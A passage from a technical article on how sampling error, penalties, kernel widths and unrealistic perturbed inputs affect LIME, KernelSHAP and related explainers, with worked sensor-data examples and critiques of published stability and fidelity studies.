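Under LIME's image defaults, $T$ is about 500 and the coefficients shrink by less than 1%. In the 16-segment example with a kernel width of 1, $T$ is about 2.3 and the coefficients shrink to roughly 30% of their least-squares size. In the 48-segment example, they shrink to about a hundred-thousandth of that size. *GLIME* describes this last case, where the penalty dominates and the explanation is close to zero.

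The ridge penalty shrinks real and accidental coefficients by about the same factor, so it hardly changes their order. A bar chart scaled to its longest bar looks nearly the same with or without the penalty, even when all the coefficients are close to zero.

Many explainers also keep only the $k$ features with the largest coefficients. This makes the explanation easier to read and, with plenty of queries, drops only small but real contributions, but with too few queries it selects the coefficients that are largest by chance. Suppose again that an output is unrelated to any of 384 features, and the explainer runs 5,000 queries and keeps ten. Those ten coefficients will typically be between 2.2 and 3.1 times their standard error, so all of them would be significant at the 5% level in an ordinary test. After a refit on the selected ten, R-squared averages about 0.013, whereas ten features chosen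 in advance would average 0.002. The explanation also omits the other 374 coefficients, which would have given the reader some idea of how large the chance coefficients were.

For KernelSHAP, a short list can also inflate the attributions of the segments it keeps, because the attributions must add up to a fixed total. If the stair climber's 24 segments contributed equally to the total of 0.75, each should get about 0.03. An explainer that keeps only ten gives those ten about 0.075 each on average and the other 14 zero.

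### What the coefficients approach

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, proved that the surrogate's coefficients converge as the number of queries grows. Unlike the mask-based versions of LIME, the tabular version divides the range of each column's training data into four bins with equal numbers of values. To make a perturbed input, it picks a bin at random for each column and draws a value from that bin. Each surrogate feature is 1 if the drawn value falls in the same bin as the explained input's value and 0 otherwise, so it is 1 a quarter of the time.

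For any model with bounded output and a surrogate without a penalty, the coefficients approach a fixed vector. With a very wide kernel, the coefficient of column $j$ approaches

$$\beta_j=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x)\mid x_j\text{ in the same bin}\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x)\mid x_j\text{ in another bin}\bigr]$$

which is the tabular counterpart of the on-minus-off difference for images. A column that the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero in this limit. That holds even if the column is strongly correlated with a useful one in the training data, because LIME draws every column independently. In any actual run, the ignored column gets zero plus sampling noise, and with several hundred columns some of that noise can reach the top of the list.

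Garreau and von Luxburg also showed that the limit describes the default software well. They ran LIME 100 times on a linear model, with 5,000 queries per run, and the default ridge penalty had almost no effect on the coefficients. The coefficients shrank visibly when $\lambda=1{,}000$.

The theorem is of little use for choosing the number of queries. It gives a sample size that guarantees a chosen accuracy with a chosen probability, and halving the permitted error quadruples that size. For 24 columns and outputs between 0 and 1, the formula gives about $10^{23}$ queries for a 95% chance of keeping the total error within 0.1. The actual error at 5,000 queries is far smaller than this implies, because the proof uses worst-case bounds at every step.

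A narrow kernel gives most perturbed inputs tiny weights. This quickly weakens the bound, because its denominator contains the average weight raised to the fourth power. Garreau and von Luxburg consider the bound hard to use for kernel widths below 1 when there are more than ten columns.

### The defaults in current software

The default number of queries varies by a factor of 200 across packages. Besides LIME, the two common packages are SHAP, whose KernelExplainer implements KernelSHAP, and Captum, a library for PyTorch models that has its own versions of LIME and KernelSHAP.

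| Explainer | Queries | Weights | Penalty | Features kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, images | 1,000 | cosine distance between masks, width 0.25 | ridge, $\lambda=1$ | all |
| LIME, tables | 5,000 | straight-line distance between masks, width $0.75\sqrt d$ | ridge, $\lambda=1$ | 10 |
| SHAP, KernelExplainer | $2d+2{,}048$ | Shapley weights | lasso, to select features | 10 |
| Captum, Lime | 25 | cosine distance between inputs, width 1 | lasso, 0.01 | those the lasso leaves |
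| Captum, KernelShap | 25 | Shapley weights, built into the drawing of masks | none | all |

LIME's image defaults draw enough samples for a window cut into 24 segments. Chance alone would give an R-squared of about 0.03, even after weighting slightly reduces the effective sample size. The image explainer keeps every coefficient, but its plotting function highlights only the top five positive ones by default.

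The tabular defaults are less suitable for raw sensor data. The LIME package's explainer for recurrent neural networks, which read a series step by step, turns every channel at every time step into a separate column, so the stair climber's window becomes 384 columns. With 5,000 queries, chance contributes about 0.08 to R-squared before the software selects its ten features. The kernel makes little difference here because, with a width of about 14.7, the weights of the perturbed copies typically vary by only 2%. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as $\sqrt{0.75d}$, or about 17 for 384 columns, which would leave the weights just as even. The surrogate is thus fitted almost equally to copies from the whole range of the training data, which keeps the effective sample size high but makes the explanation less local.

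SHAP's rule gives 2,096 queries for 24 segments and 2,816 for 384 readings. If all queries counted equally, chance would contribute about 0.01 in the first case and 0.14 in the second, and the uneven Shapley weights can raise those figures. Until version 0.47.0, the SHAP package used a statistical criterion to choose the number of features whenever it had run less than a fifth of all possible masks. It now keeps ten features by default, so segments may disappear from an explanation after an upgrade even though the model is unchanged.

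Captum's defaults are the most prone to overfitting. Its *KernelShap* runs 25 queries and fits a linear regression with no penalty. With 24 segments, the fit will normally be perfect, whatever the model does. With 384 separate readings, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit perfectly. Captum draws its masks in proportion to the Shapley weights so that all queries count equally, but this helps little with only 25 queries. *GLIME* uses the same idea to make LIME more stable.

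Captum's version of LIME also runs 25 queries by default, although its documentation gives 50 in places. Captum's kernel is almost flat. With zeros as the fill value, even a completely erased window has a weight of 0.61, and a copy that retains half of the window's sum of squared readings has a weight of 0.96.

The lasso offers some protection. With coin-flip masks and enough queries, a penalty of 0.01 shrinks each coefficient by about 0.04 and removes any smaller than that. In the two-stride example, however, 25 queries produce accidental associations of around 0.13, so the lasso would keep many of them. If each of the 384 readings is its own feature, it can keep up to 24 features. The threshold is also in the units of the model's output, so 0.04 is noticeable for a probability but negligible for a model that predicts an engine's remaining life in flights.

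Captum's documentation recommends grouping readings into a small number of features, and its code example runs 200 queries for 16 features, which lowers the R-squared due to chance to 0.08. The library does not enforce either precaution. Its Lime code issues a warning about speed and memory above 10,000 features, but a user who explains 384 readings with 25 queries gets a full set of attributions and no warning.

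## How many queries are enough, and which methods reduce sampling error?

The number of queries an explanation needs depends on the smallest difference it has to show. Take the stair climber's window again, with 24 segments, coin-flip masks, equal weights and a typical misfit $\sigma$ of 0.19. Each coefficient has a standard error of about $2\sigma/\sqrt n$, so the gap between two coefficients has a standard error of about $\sqrt 8\,\sigma/\sqrt n$. For a 95% chance of ranking two segments correctly, an engineer needs about

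$$n\approx\frac{8\,(1.645)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

queries, where $\Delta$ is the true gap. That is about 80 queries for a gap of 0.10, 2,000 for a gap of 0.02 and 8,000 for a gap of 0.01. If two segments contribute equally, no number of queries will settle their order. The engineer knows neither $\sigma$ nor $\Delta$ in advance, so a fixed default will be wasteful for some windows and too small for others.

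### How much do explanations change between runs?

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, trained a random forest to classify breast tumours from 30 measurements. They ran LIME 100 times on the same record, with 1,000 perturbed inputs per run, and kept the top five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently in the top five, and their ranks varied between runs.

Most studies score this kind of agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Two top-five lists that share three features score 3/7, or 0.43. Over 50 tumour records, LIME's top-five lists averaged 0.80. For a recurrent network that predicts sepsis from hospital records, they averaged 0.34, so two runs typically shared two or three features out of five. The sepsis model's input is more like a sensor window. It covers 25 variables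 over 24 hours, and LIME treats it as 600 separate features.

For images, *GLIME* shows two LIME explanations of one photograph, generated with the same settings except for the random seed. Their Jaccard index is below 0.4, even though each explanation used 16,384 perturbed inputs. LIME can be more stable than this on images. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) compares ten LIME explanations for each of 100 images, keeping the superpixels fixed. The rankings of the top ten superpixels had an average Kendall's W of 0.889, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the instability in *GLIME*'s example is largely due to the tiny weights its analysis assumes.

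### Adding queries until the order settles

S-LIME, which is a different method from the s-LIME of Gaudel et al., chooses the number of queries while it runs. It uses the lasso, which adds features to the surrogate one at a time. The next feature is always the one most correlated with the residual, the part of the model's output that the surrogate doesn't yet account for. S-LIME checks whether a new sample would probably lead to the same choice:

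1. Draw $n$ perturbed inputs, for example 1,000, and run the model on them.
2. At each step, take the two features most correlated with the residual, and call their estimated correlations $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$.
3. Accept the leading feature if
$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2> Z_\alpha\sqrt{2\hat v/n}$$
where $\hat v$ is the estimated variance of one query's contribution to the gap and $Z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a 5% error rate. The 2 is there because a second run would have sampling error of its own.
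4. If the gap is too small, increase the sample to $n'=n\,(Z_\alpha/Z_p)^2$, where $Z_p$ is the gap divided by the square root in step 3, and start again.

If 1,000 queries give a $Z_p$ of 0.8, for instance, the next attempt uses about 4,200. The user sets a cap on queries, because the procedure would otherwise never stop when two features are equally important.

The Jaccard indices below are averages over 50 records from each dataset, with 20 runs per record:

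| Features in the list | Tumours, LIME | Tumours, S-LIME | Sepsis, LIME | Sepsis, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 |

LIME always used 1,000 queries, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for the tumour data and 100,000 for the sepsis data. Most of the improvement therefore probably comes from the extra queries, and S-LIME's own contribution is a rule for when to stop querying. Zhou and colleagues also warn that even a stable linear surrogate with a few features may not suit a recurrent network.

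Some of the instability comes from the lasso itself. In one example, the model is exactly linear, with coefficients of 1, 0.75 and 0.70 on three independent features. Even with 1,000 samples, the lasso picked the second and third features in the wrong order about 20% of the time. When it chooses between them, the residual still contains the effects of both, which act as noise. An ordinary least-squares fit of all three coefficients would have been exact after four queries. An engineer with 24 segments can avoid this problem by fitting all the coefficients before deciding which ones to show.

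A different approach is to report how uncertain each coefficient is. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduced BayesLIME, which gives every coefficient a credible interval, a range that contains the coefficient with a stated probability if the method's assumptions hold. BayesLIME assumes that the model's output equals the surrogate's output plus a normally distributed error, and that this error has a larger variance for inputs with a lower weight. The middle of each interval is the coefficient that LIME's ridge regression would give, so the intervals require no additional queries. In one example from COMPAS, a dataset on criminal reoffending, the intervals after 100 queries overlapped so much that no feature was clearly the most important, but after 2,000 queries one feature clearly was.

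The same calculation estimates how many more queries an explanation needs:

$$G=\frac{4\hat\sigma^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/z)^2}-S$$

Here $S$ is the number of queries already run, $\hat\sigma^2$ is their average weighted squared error, $\bar\pi$ is their average weight, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Slack and colleagues call $W$ the width of the interval, but in the formula it is half the width. In the two-stride example, estimating each coefficient to within 0.02 takes about 1,400 queries in total.

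The estimate depends on how good the first batch of queries is. With 30 queries for 25 coefficients, the regression overfits and its residuals are much smaller than the surrogate's true error, so $\hat\sigma^2$ and $G$ are both too small. With a narrow kernel, BayesLIME's intervals are also too narrow, for the same reason that Visani and colleagues' intervals are.

To save queries, BayesLIME can use "focused sampling", which mostly runs the model on the perturbed inputs where the surrogate's output is most uncertain. Slack and colleagues report that this made explanations up to twice as fast to compute, and that their explanations were 53% more stable on average than those of LIME and SHAP. Focused sampling may have a drawback, because it changes the mix of masks. If the model isn't linear, this can change the best-fitting line.

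Slack and colleagues also prove that, as the number of queries grows, the uncertainty about the coefficients shrinks to zero, while a separate error term converges to the bias of the linear surrogate. A coefficient can therefore have a very narrow interval even when the surrogate fits the model badly, so users should also check the error term.

### Drawing the perturbed inputs that matter

Instead of drawing masks by coin flip and weighting them afterwards, *GLIME* builds the weight into the draw. In its version of LIME, each segment stays on with probability

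$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1/s^2}}$$

where $s$ is the kernel width, and every perturbed input then counts equally. With unlimited queries, the two methods arrive at the same coefficients. At a kernel width of 1, $p$ is 0.73, and a typical copy of the stair climber's window keeps 17 or 18 of its 24 segments. All 1,000 queries then count in full, whereas 1,000 coin-flip queries with weights would count as only about ten.

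*GLIME* reports experiments on 100 ImageNet photographs, with ten random seeds each. At a kernel width of 0.25, LIME's top-20 lists had a Jaccard index of about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 queries, while *GLIME*'s lists were stable with 200 to 400.

That result is hard to interpret because, at a width of 0.25, the formula switches a segment off only about once in nine million draws. For 24 segments and 400 queries, the chance that even one segment is ever off is about one in 900. The sample would therefore almost always be 400 copies of the unaltered input, which give the same list on every run, whatever the model does. If the experiment used the formula as printed, the stability at that width does not indicate how good the explanations are. Better evidence for *GLIME* is that it also needed fewer queries than LIME at wider kernels, where the masks do vary.

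Another variant in the same paper adds Gaussian noise to the input instead of switching segments off. It was also stable with 200 to 400 queries, but it fits the surrogate on a different distribution, so its coefficients don't estimate LIME's.

### Scoring stability

The simplest check on any of these methods is to run the explanation several times. Visani and colleagues summarise the repeats with two indices. One of them, the variables index, is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common, taken over every pair of runs. Two lists of ten features with seven in common score 0.7 on this index, but their Jaccard index is 7/13, or 0.54, so the two measures aren't directly comparable.

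The coefficients index puts a 95% confidence interval around each coefficient in each run. For each feature, it measures how often the intervals from two runs overlap, then averages over the features. Visani and colleagues take a high value as a sign that the coefficients are reliable. But fewer queries give wider intervals, and wide intervals overlap easily. If the intervals are correct, about 99% of pairs will overlap whether the explainer ran 100 queries or 100,000, so a coefficient known to within 0.2 can score as high as one known to within 0.002.

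A low value is more informative, because it suggests that the intervals are too narrow. In the earlier example with 16 segments and a kernel width of 1, they were almost five times too narrow, and fewer than half of the pairs would overlap.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ask instead how far down a ranking the order can be trusted. They run the explainer 50 times and estimate the distribution of each feature's attributions. The distance between two features is 1 minus the area that their two curves share, divided by the area that they cover together. For two normal curves with the same standard deviation $\tau$ and a gap of $\Delta$ between their means, this works out as

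$$d=\frac{2\Phi(u)-1}{\Phi(u)},\qquad u=\frac{\Delta}{2\tau}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Attributions of 0.20 and 0.16 that vary by 0.02 between runs are 0.81 apart. If they vary by 0.04, the distance falls to 0.55. The user sets a threshold, and the ranking counts as reliable down to the largest $k$ for which every pair among the top $k$ features exceeds it.

On a random forest and four tabular datasets, SHAP's $k$ was at least as large as LIME's for 74% to 100% of the records, depending on the dataset. On two of the datasets, SHAP's attributions were practically identical across all runs.

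Explanations can also vary between runs because some models have uncertain parameters, and each draw of the parameters gives a slightly different model. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of disturbances in electric power signals, splits the variance of an explanation into model variability and explainer variability. More queries reduce only explainer variability. The study runs LIME once per draw, which measures the total variance but can't separate the two parts. Separating them would require explaining each drawn model several times.

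### Trading fit for stability

A wider kernel makes the coefficients steadier but usually worsens the surrogate's fit. *OptiLIME* automates the compromise. The user chooses a target R-squared, such as 0.9, and the software looks for the largest kernel width that still reaches it. It does this by maximising

$$l=\begin{cases}R^2 & \text{if } R^2\le \tilde R^2\\ 2\tilde R^2-R^2 & \text{if } R^2>\tilde R^2\end{cases}$$

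where $\tilde R^2$ is the target. With a target of 0.9, a width that gives 0.95 scores 0.85, the same as a width that falls short by 0.05. The software tries some widths at random and then uses the results to choose further ones. In a test on a model of survival over 20 years, with ten random and 30 guided trials, each explanation took a little over two minutes on a laptop. A 49-year-old's explanation needed a narrower kernel than a 65-year-old's to reach the same fit, and it was less stable.

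This R-squared is a weak measure of fit because it is calculated on the same queries used to train the surrogate. With 24 segments, 1,000 coin-flip queries and a width of 1, there are only about ten effective queries to determine 25 coefficients, so an unpenalised fit would have an R-squared close to 1 for any model. A search that favours widths with a high R-squared can therefore select one that overfits. Scoring each width on fresh perturbed inputs would prevent this but take more queries.

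*OptiLIME* also recommends dropping the ridge penalty because a model's outputs contain no noise, but this overlooks the misfit between the surrogate and the model. The penalty explains an apparent conflict between *OptiLIME* and *GLIME*. *GLIME* found that LIME's R-squared was close to zero at kernel widths of 0.25 and 0.5, while *OptiLIME* found that narrower kernels raise it. When the weights are tiny, the penalty pushes the coefficients and the R-squared towards zero. Without the penalty, the surrogate can closely fit the few queries that still have substantial weight. In both cases, R-squared is a poor guide to how well the surrogate would match the model on new inputs.

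### DLIME and the difference between repeatable and right

*DLIME* (Zafar and Khan, 2019) removes the randomness from LIME by replacing its random perturbed inputs with records from the model's training data. The method first groups these records by hierarchical clustering, which starts with every record on its own and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. To explain a new record, it finds the nearest training record and fits a linear regression to the model's outputs for every record in the same cluster.

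Zafar and Khan ran LIME and DLIME ten times each on one record from each of three medical datasets, using two models per dataset. The average Jaccard distance between runs (1 minus the Jaccard index) was between 9% and 58% for LIME and exactly zero for DLIME.

The procedure has no random step, so it gives the same result on every run and had to score zero. Ordinary LIME with a fixed random seed would also score zero, but its coefficients would contain as much sampling error as before, because the seed only makes the error the same each time.

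Zafar and Khan did not measure DLIME's fidelity. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) later did, on eight tabular datasets, in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*. DLIME's stability was a perfect 1.000 on all eight, but its R-squared ranged from 0.26 to 0.76. Its R-squared was higher than ordinary LIME's on four datasets and lower on the other four.

Unlike LIME, DLIME also can't run more queries, because it has only the training records in one cluster. One of the three datasets, on hepatitis patients, had 80 usable records, 64 of them for training. With two clusters, that is an average of 32 records per cluster for 20 features. A regression with that many records and features would have an average R-squared of about 0.65 even if the model's outputs were unrelated to the features. Zafar and Khan acknowledge that the number of records may affect the accuracy of the explanations, and Visani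 and colleagues point out that the fit may be bad wherever training records are sparse. With two clusters, a "local" explanation can also be fitted to half of the training data.

### Do more flexible surrogates overfit more?

Some recent methods change the surrogate or its inputs more radically. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) keeps a linear surrogate but fits it along the model's decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. It draws 150 points close to the input by adding a little noise. It alters each point just enough to change the model's decision, then alters the result just enough to change it back. This gives 150 pairs of altered points, with the two points in each pair on opposite sides of the boundary. ABLE then fits a logistic regression, which turns a linear formula into a probability, to separate the 300 points.

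Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE on 18 neural networks trained on tabular data. Its best version averaged an R-squared of 0.906, against 0.502 for LIME and GLIME. These scores are on held-out data, so they are more convincing than LIME's own R-squared. But each method was scored on its own neighbourhood, so the scores do not show which surrogate is more accurate on the same inputs. Unlike LIME, three of ABLE's four versions need the model's gradients. The fourth only queries the model, and averaged 0.831.

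The tests used 6 to 54 features. With the stair climber's 384 raw readings as features, ABLE would have to fit 385 coefficients to its default of 300 points. A linear formula can generally separate that few points perfectly however they are labelled, so ABLE would need many more.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos replace the linear surrogate with a neural decision tree. They fit an ordinary decision tree to the perturbed inputs, then convert it into a small neural network with gradual instead of sharp splits, and train that network further. The neural tree had a higher R-squared than linear LIME on seven of the eight datasets. On California house prices, R-squared was 0.30 with linear LIME and 0.96 with the neural tree.

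Stability mostly fell. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measure it by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two explanations have the same proportions. It dropped from 0.980 to 0.816 on images of handwritten digits but hardly changed on several other datasets. Cosine similarity is a lenient score because it stays above 0.99 even if the two largest attributions are 0.20 and 0.19 and they swap places.

A more flexible surrogate can overfit more easily. A tree that keeps splitting until every leaf contains one query will fit any sample perfectly. But flexibility can also reduce sampling error, because it leaves less misfit. In the two-stride example, a tree with two splits can reproduce the classifier exactly. If it splits on the right two segments, no misfit remains to cause accidental attributions, but with too few queries it may split on the wrong ones.

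An engineer can tell a real gain from overfitting by giving both surrogates the same number of queries and comparing them on fresh masks. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measure R-squared on perturbed inputs but do not specify whether the surrogate was fitted to those same inputs, so some of the reported gain could be overfitting. They also suggest that lower stability might be useful, since more varied explanations give more chances of finding a faithful one. This only helps a user who sees several explanations and can compare their held-out fidelity. More queries may not remove all of the variation, because the network's training starts from random settings and can produce different results even on the same sample.

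## Does agreement on perturbed inputs carry over to real readings?

Extra queries bring a surrogate closer to the model only on the distribution of perturbed inputs used to fit it. If no sensor would produce those inputs, a closer match on them may not improve the explanation of a real reading.

Suppose two temperature probes, A and B, sit side by side on an engine, and their readings never differ by more than 2 degrees. A model's fault score rises by 0.01 for each degree on probe A. If A is more than 2 degrees hotter than B, the model also adds a mismatch penalty of 0.02 for each degree of difference beyond 2. Real readings never trigger the penalty, so training could not have corrected it.

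An explainer varies the two probe readings independently, each with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. Only about 11% of the perturbed inputs keep the probes within 2 degrees of each other, and 44% trigger the penalty. With equal weights and unlimited queries, the surrogate gives A a coefficient of 0.019 and B a coefficient of −0.009, so an engineer might conclude that heat at probe B lowers the fault score. The surrogate's R-squared is 0.86 on fresh perturbed inputs. On real readings, where both probes rise and fall together with the same standard deviation, it is only 0.12 because the surrogate's output is always about 0.09 too high.

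### What models do where they have no data

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, showed how a feature with no effect on the outcome can look important. They generated 200 points with two features correlated at 0.9, where the outcome was the first feature plus a little noise. Wherever there is data, the predictions of a random forest trained on such points are largely unaffected by the second feature. But the training data has no points where one feature is high and the other low. In these regions without data, each tree predicts an average from a neighbouring region that has data, and in some trees the second feature determines which region. Changing the second feature alone therefore changes the forest's output. The predictions of neural networks trained on the same kind of data also differed from one another much more in the regions without data than elsewhere.

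Hooker and Mentch criticise measures of a feature's importance over a whole dataset, but exempt LIME because it uses the model's outputs close to real inputs. That would be fair for a narrow neighbourhood, but LIME's tabular software uses a wide one by default. In *LIME and Sampling*, Gruber notes that the R and Python versions draw each feature from its own distribution, which removes any correlation between features. Gruber warns that a surrogate could then fit well and still mislead, but did not encounter this in practice, and suggests that most common models do not behave erratically where data is sparse.

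In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) did run into it in a test that closely resembles a set of redundant sensors. Each of their 10,000 synthetic records contains 20 noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the 1% of records that are outliers, the first five readings follow the opposite value. An isolation forest, a model that detects unusual records, classified every record correctly. A correct explanation of an outlier should give its five largest attributions to the five readings that disagree with the rest.

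Shapley values computed by splicing in readings from other records failed this test in a quarter of cases with very little noise and in two thirds of cases with the most noise. The splicing caused these errors because mixing a record whose hidden value is 0 with one whose hidden value is 1 creates an outlier, even if the five faulty readings are absent. Far fewer explanations were wrong when Frye and colleagues drew replacements that fitted the remaining readings.

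### Burger's three experiments

Burger separately measured how well a surrogate fits near the explained input, how realistic the perturbed inputs are, and how much the choice of sampler changes the explanation. The data were synthetic or tabular, and none came from sensors.

To measure fit, Burger trained a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points and picked 50 inputs to which the network assigned nearly equal probabilities for the two classes. For each input, Burger fitted a logistic surrogate to 3,000 perturbed inputs and tested it on 4,500 new ones from the same distribution.

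| Distance from explained input | Share of test inputs | Squared error | Target-Model Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| All | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

The overall error is half the error near the explained input, because so few test inputs fall there. At the explained inputs themselves, where the network's probability was about 0.5, the surrogate was off by 0.19 on average. Burger's inputs had only two features. With 24 features and the same noise, practically no test inputs would fall within 0.3 of the explained one, so the overall score would not measure the surrogate's error in that region.

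Target-Model Skill, in the last column, compares the surrogate's error with that of a simpler predictor:

$$\mathrm{TMS}_\mu(g;r)=1-\frac{D_\mu(g,f)}{D_\mu(r,f)}$$

Here $D_\mu$ is the average squared error on the evaluation distribution $\mu$, and $r$ is a reference predictor. Burger's reference was a constant, the model's average output on the inputs used to fit the surrogate. A value of 1 means an exact match, as with R-squared, but 0 means the surrogate does no better than the chosen reference.

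The score depends heavily on the reference. For the two probes, the surrogate's skill on real readings is 0.53 when the reference is the model's average output on the perturbed inputs, but only 0.12, the same as R-squared, when the reference is the model's average output on real readings. A skill score is hard to interpret unless its author reports the reference and the evaluation distribution.

Burger next tested how realistic the perturbed inputs were, using two features with a correlation of 0.95. An input counted as low-density if it was less likely than roughly 90% of the reference data. With noise half as large as the features' natural spread, 38.3% of inputs were low-density under independent sampling, against 1.2% under sampling that preserved the covariance. In measurements of breast tumours, radius and perimeter are almost perfectly correlated, and independent sampling produced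 66.4% low-density inputs, against 11.7% when the covariance was preserved. For radius and texture, which are only weakly correlated, the corresponding figures were 7.5% and 7.3%. The two probes are much more like radius and perimeter than radius and texture.

On five columns of census data, about 73% of the perturbed inputs broke a physical limit, whether the Gaussian noise was independent or preserved the covariance. Burger calls this share of impossible inputs "probability leakage". Most of these inputs had a negative capital gain or loss. If both values are zero for the person whose prediction is being explained, independent noise makes each negative half the time, so at least one is negative 75% of the time. Any sensor channel that rests at its lowest possible value, such as a flow meter on a closed pipe, would have the same problem.

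Burger's remaining experiment compared LIME's own sampler with resampling nearby records, using a random forest that took six census columns as input. The two methods gave different top features in 90% of cases, while a second draw from the same nearby records changed the top feature in 8%. On the 50 nearest real records held back from fitting, LIME's squared error was 0.0172, against 0.0064 for resampling.

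That comparison somewhat favours resampling, because the test records resemble the ones used to fit its surrogates. LIME's sampler also draws from a wider region and ignores correlations. Shuffling the columns of the nearby records ignores correlations too, but it barely changed the error, so the width of the region probably mattered more on this dataset. For channels as closely correlated as the two probes, losing the correlations could easily matter more.

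### Testing for a shift between perturbed and real data

Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, tested whether LIME's perturbed inputs could have come from the same distribution as real data. For each of 717 newsgroup messages, they used maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two samples, to compare LIME's altered copies with the nearest training messages. With 20 or more messages per sample, the test rejected a common distribution for all 717. The model's outputs on the two samples also differed for 72% of the messages with samples of 20 and for all but one with samples of 100.

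The same tests on photographs also showed a shift in every comparison. But these comparisons were between altered copies of one photograph and random photographs of the same predicted class. Copies of a single photograph would differ from such a collection no matter how realistic the copies were.

Rahnama and Boström also report that the divergence grew with the sample size. In the photograph tests it almost exactly doubled whenever the sample doubled, which suggests that the growth comes from how the statistic scales rather than from a larger shift. They found that larger shifts went with lower fidelity only in some cases, so a detectable shift doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong.

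### Where to centre the neighbourhood

Even realistic perturbed inputs can produce a poor local explanation if they lie too far from the input being explained. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) applied LIME to three inputs in different parts of the two-crescent data. The model's decision boundary ran in a different direction near each input, but the three lines LIME fitted had similar slopes. LIME had sampled across the whole dataset and weighted the samples by distance, so features that mattered overall hid the ones that mattered locally.

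Their alternative centres the sample on the model's decision boundary. It searches outwards from the explained input in growing spheres until the predicted class changes, then draws perturbed inputs evenly from a ball around the point where it changed. This sample is likely to contain both classes, whereas a small ball around the explained input might contain only one, leaving the surrogate no boundary to learn.

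Laugel and colleagues used AUC to score each surrogate on points close to the explained input. AUC is the chance that the surrogate ranks a random point of one class above a random point of the other. On four UCI datasets, LIME averaged between 0.64 and 0.86, and their method between 0.79 and 0.98. Narrowing LIME's kernel helped much less, adding at most 0.03 to the score and lowering it on one dataset.

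The test points were synthetic, so these scores don't show how well the surrogates match the model on real data. A ball around the boundary also moves the two probes apart, as LIME does. The right centre isn't enough by itself either. Burger's 50 explained inputs already lay on the boundary, but the error was still highest there because most of the perturbed inputs landed far away.

### What realistic inputs cost

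An engineer can avoid impossible inputs by fitting the surrogate to recorded readings near the explained one, as Rahnama and Boström suggest. None of the inputs that Burger resampled broke a physical limit. But nearby readings are limited, and strongly correlated channels make the coefficients very imprecise. If the difference between the two probes has a standard deviation of half a degree, their correlation is about 0.999. Each coefficient's standard error is then about 20 times as large as it would be for independent probes with the same spread and misfit. Matching the precision of 1,000 queries with independent probes would take about 400,000 recorded readings.

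One compromise between shuffling freely and using only recorded values is to limit how far shuffling can move a value. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) does this and reports that it identifies the important variables much better than free shuffling does. The paper concerns importance over a whole dataset, not single predictions.

For signals, the explainer can generate new segments that behave like the recorded ones. *NVExplain* (2026), a method for explaining forecasting models, resamples blocks of the series and changes the strength of its component frequencies, which preserves continuity and seasonal cycles. It then fits a linear surrogate with a lasso penalty to the model's forecasts. Changing the strength of a frequency could still push a reading outside the sensor's range, so an engineer would need to check for that separately.

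A more ambitious approach is to train a second model to fill in the missing segments. In *Explaining time series classifiers through meaningful perturbation and optimisation*, Meng, Wagner and Triguero (2023) trained a neural network to do this for multi-channel series, along with another network trained to distinguish the filled-in series from real ones. They then replaced 20% or 50% of the readings in test series with zeros, noise or generated values. According to *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026), unrealistic masked inputs are still a critical flaw of explanations that mask or alter parts of a time series.

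Classifiers were generally more accurate with the generated values. The exception was a dataset of insect wingbeats, where zeros worked better. About 57% of its values were missing, and Meng and colleagues had filled them with zeros before training, so the classifier had learned from data that was mostly zeros.

The benefit to LIME was less clear. Meng and colleagues judged an explanation by how few readings they had to replace, starting with those given the largest attributions, before the classifier's prediction changed. LIME with generated values needed fewer replacements than LIME with zeros on 11 of 19 time-series datasets and more on the other eight. The same generator supplied the replacements in this test, which should if anything have favoured the generated version. Using generated values also made each explanation take up to about twice as long, not counting the time to train the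 generator. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations can only be as good as the generator.

A good generator also changes what the attributions mean. If the explainer switches off probe A, the generator can restore its reading almost exactly from probe B, so the model's output barely changes unless both probes are off. This is like the two-stride example, where either stride was enough for a high score. With coin-flip masks, the best linear fit splits the effect equally between the probes, even if the model ignores B, and its R-squared is only two thirds.

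Discarding perturbed inputs that break known limits takes less computation, and it requires no model queries if the check comes before the model runs. At Burger's leakage rate of 73%, the explainer would draw nearly four candidates for each one it kept. However, the remaining inputs are lopsided, with only increases left around a reading of zero.

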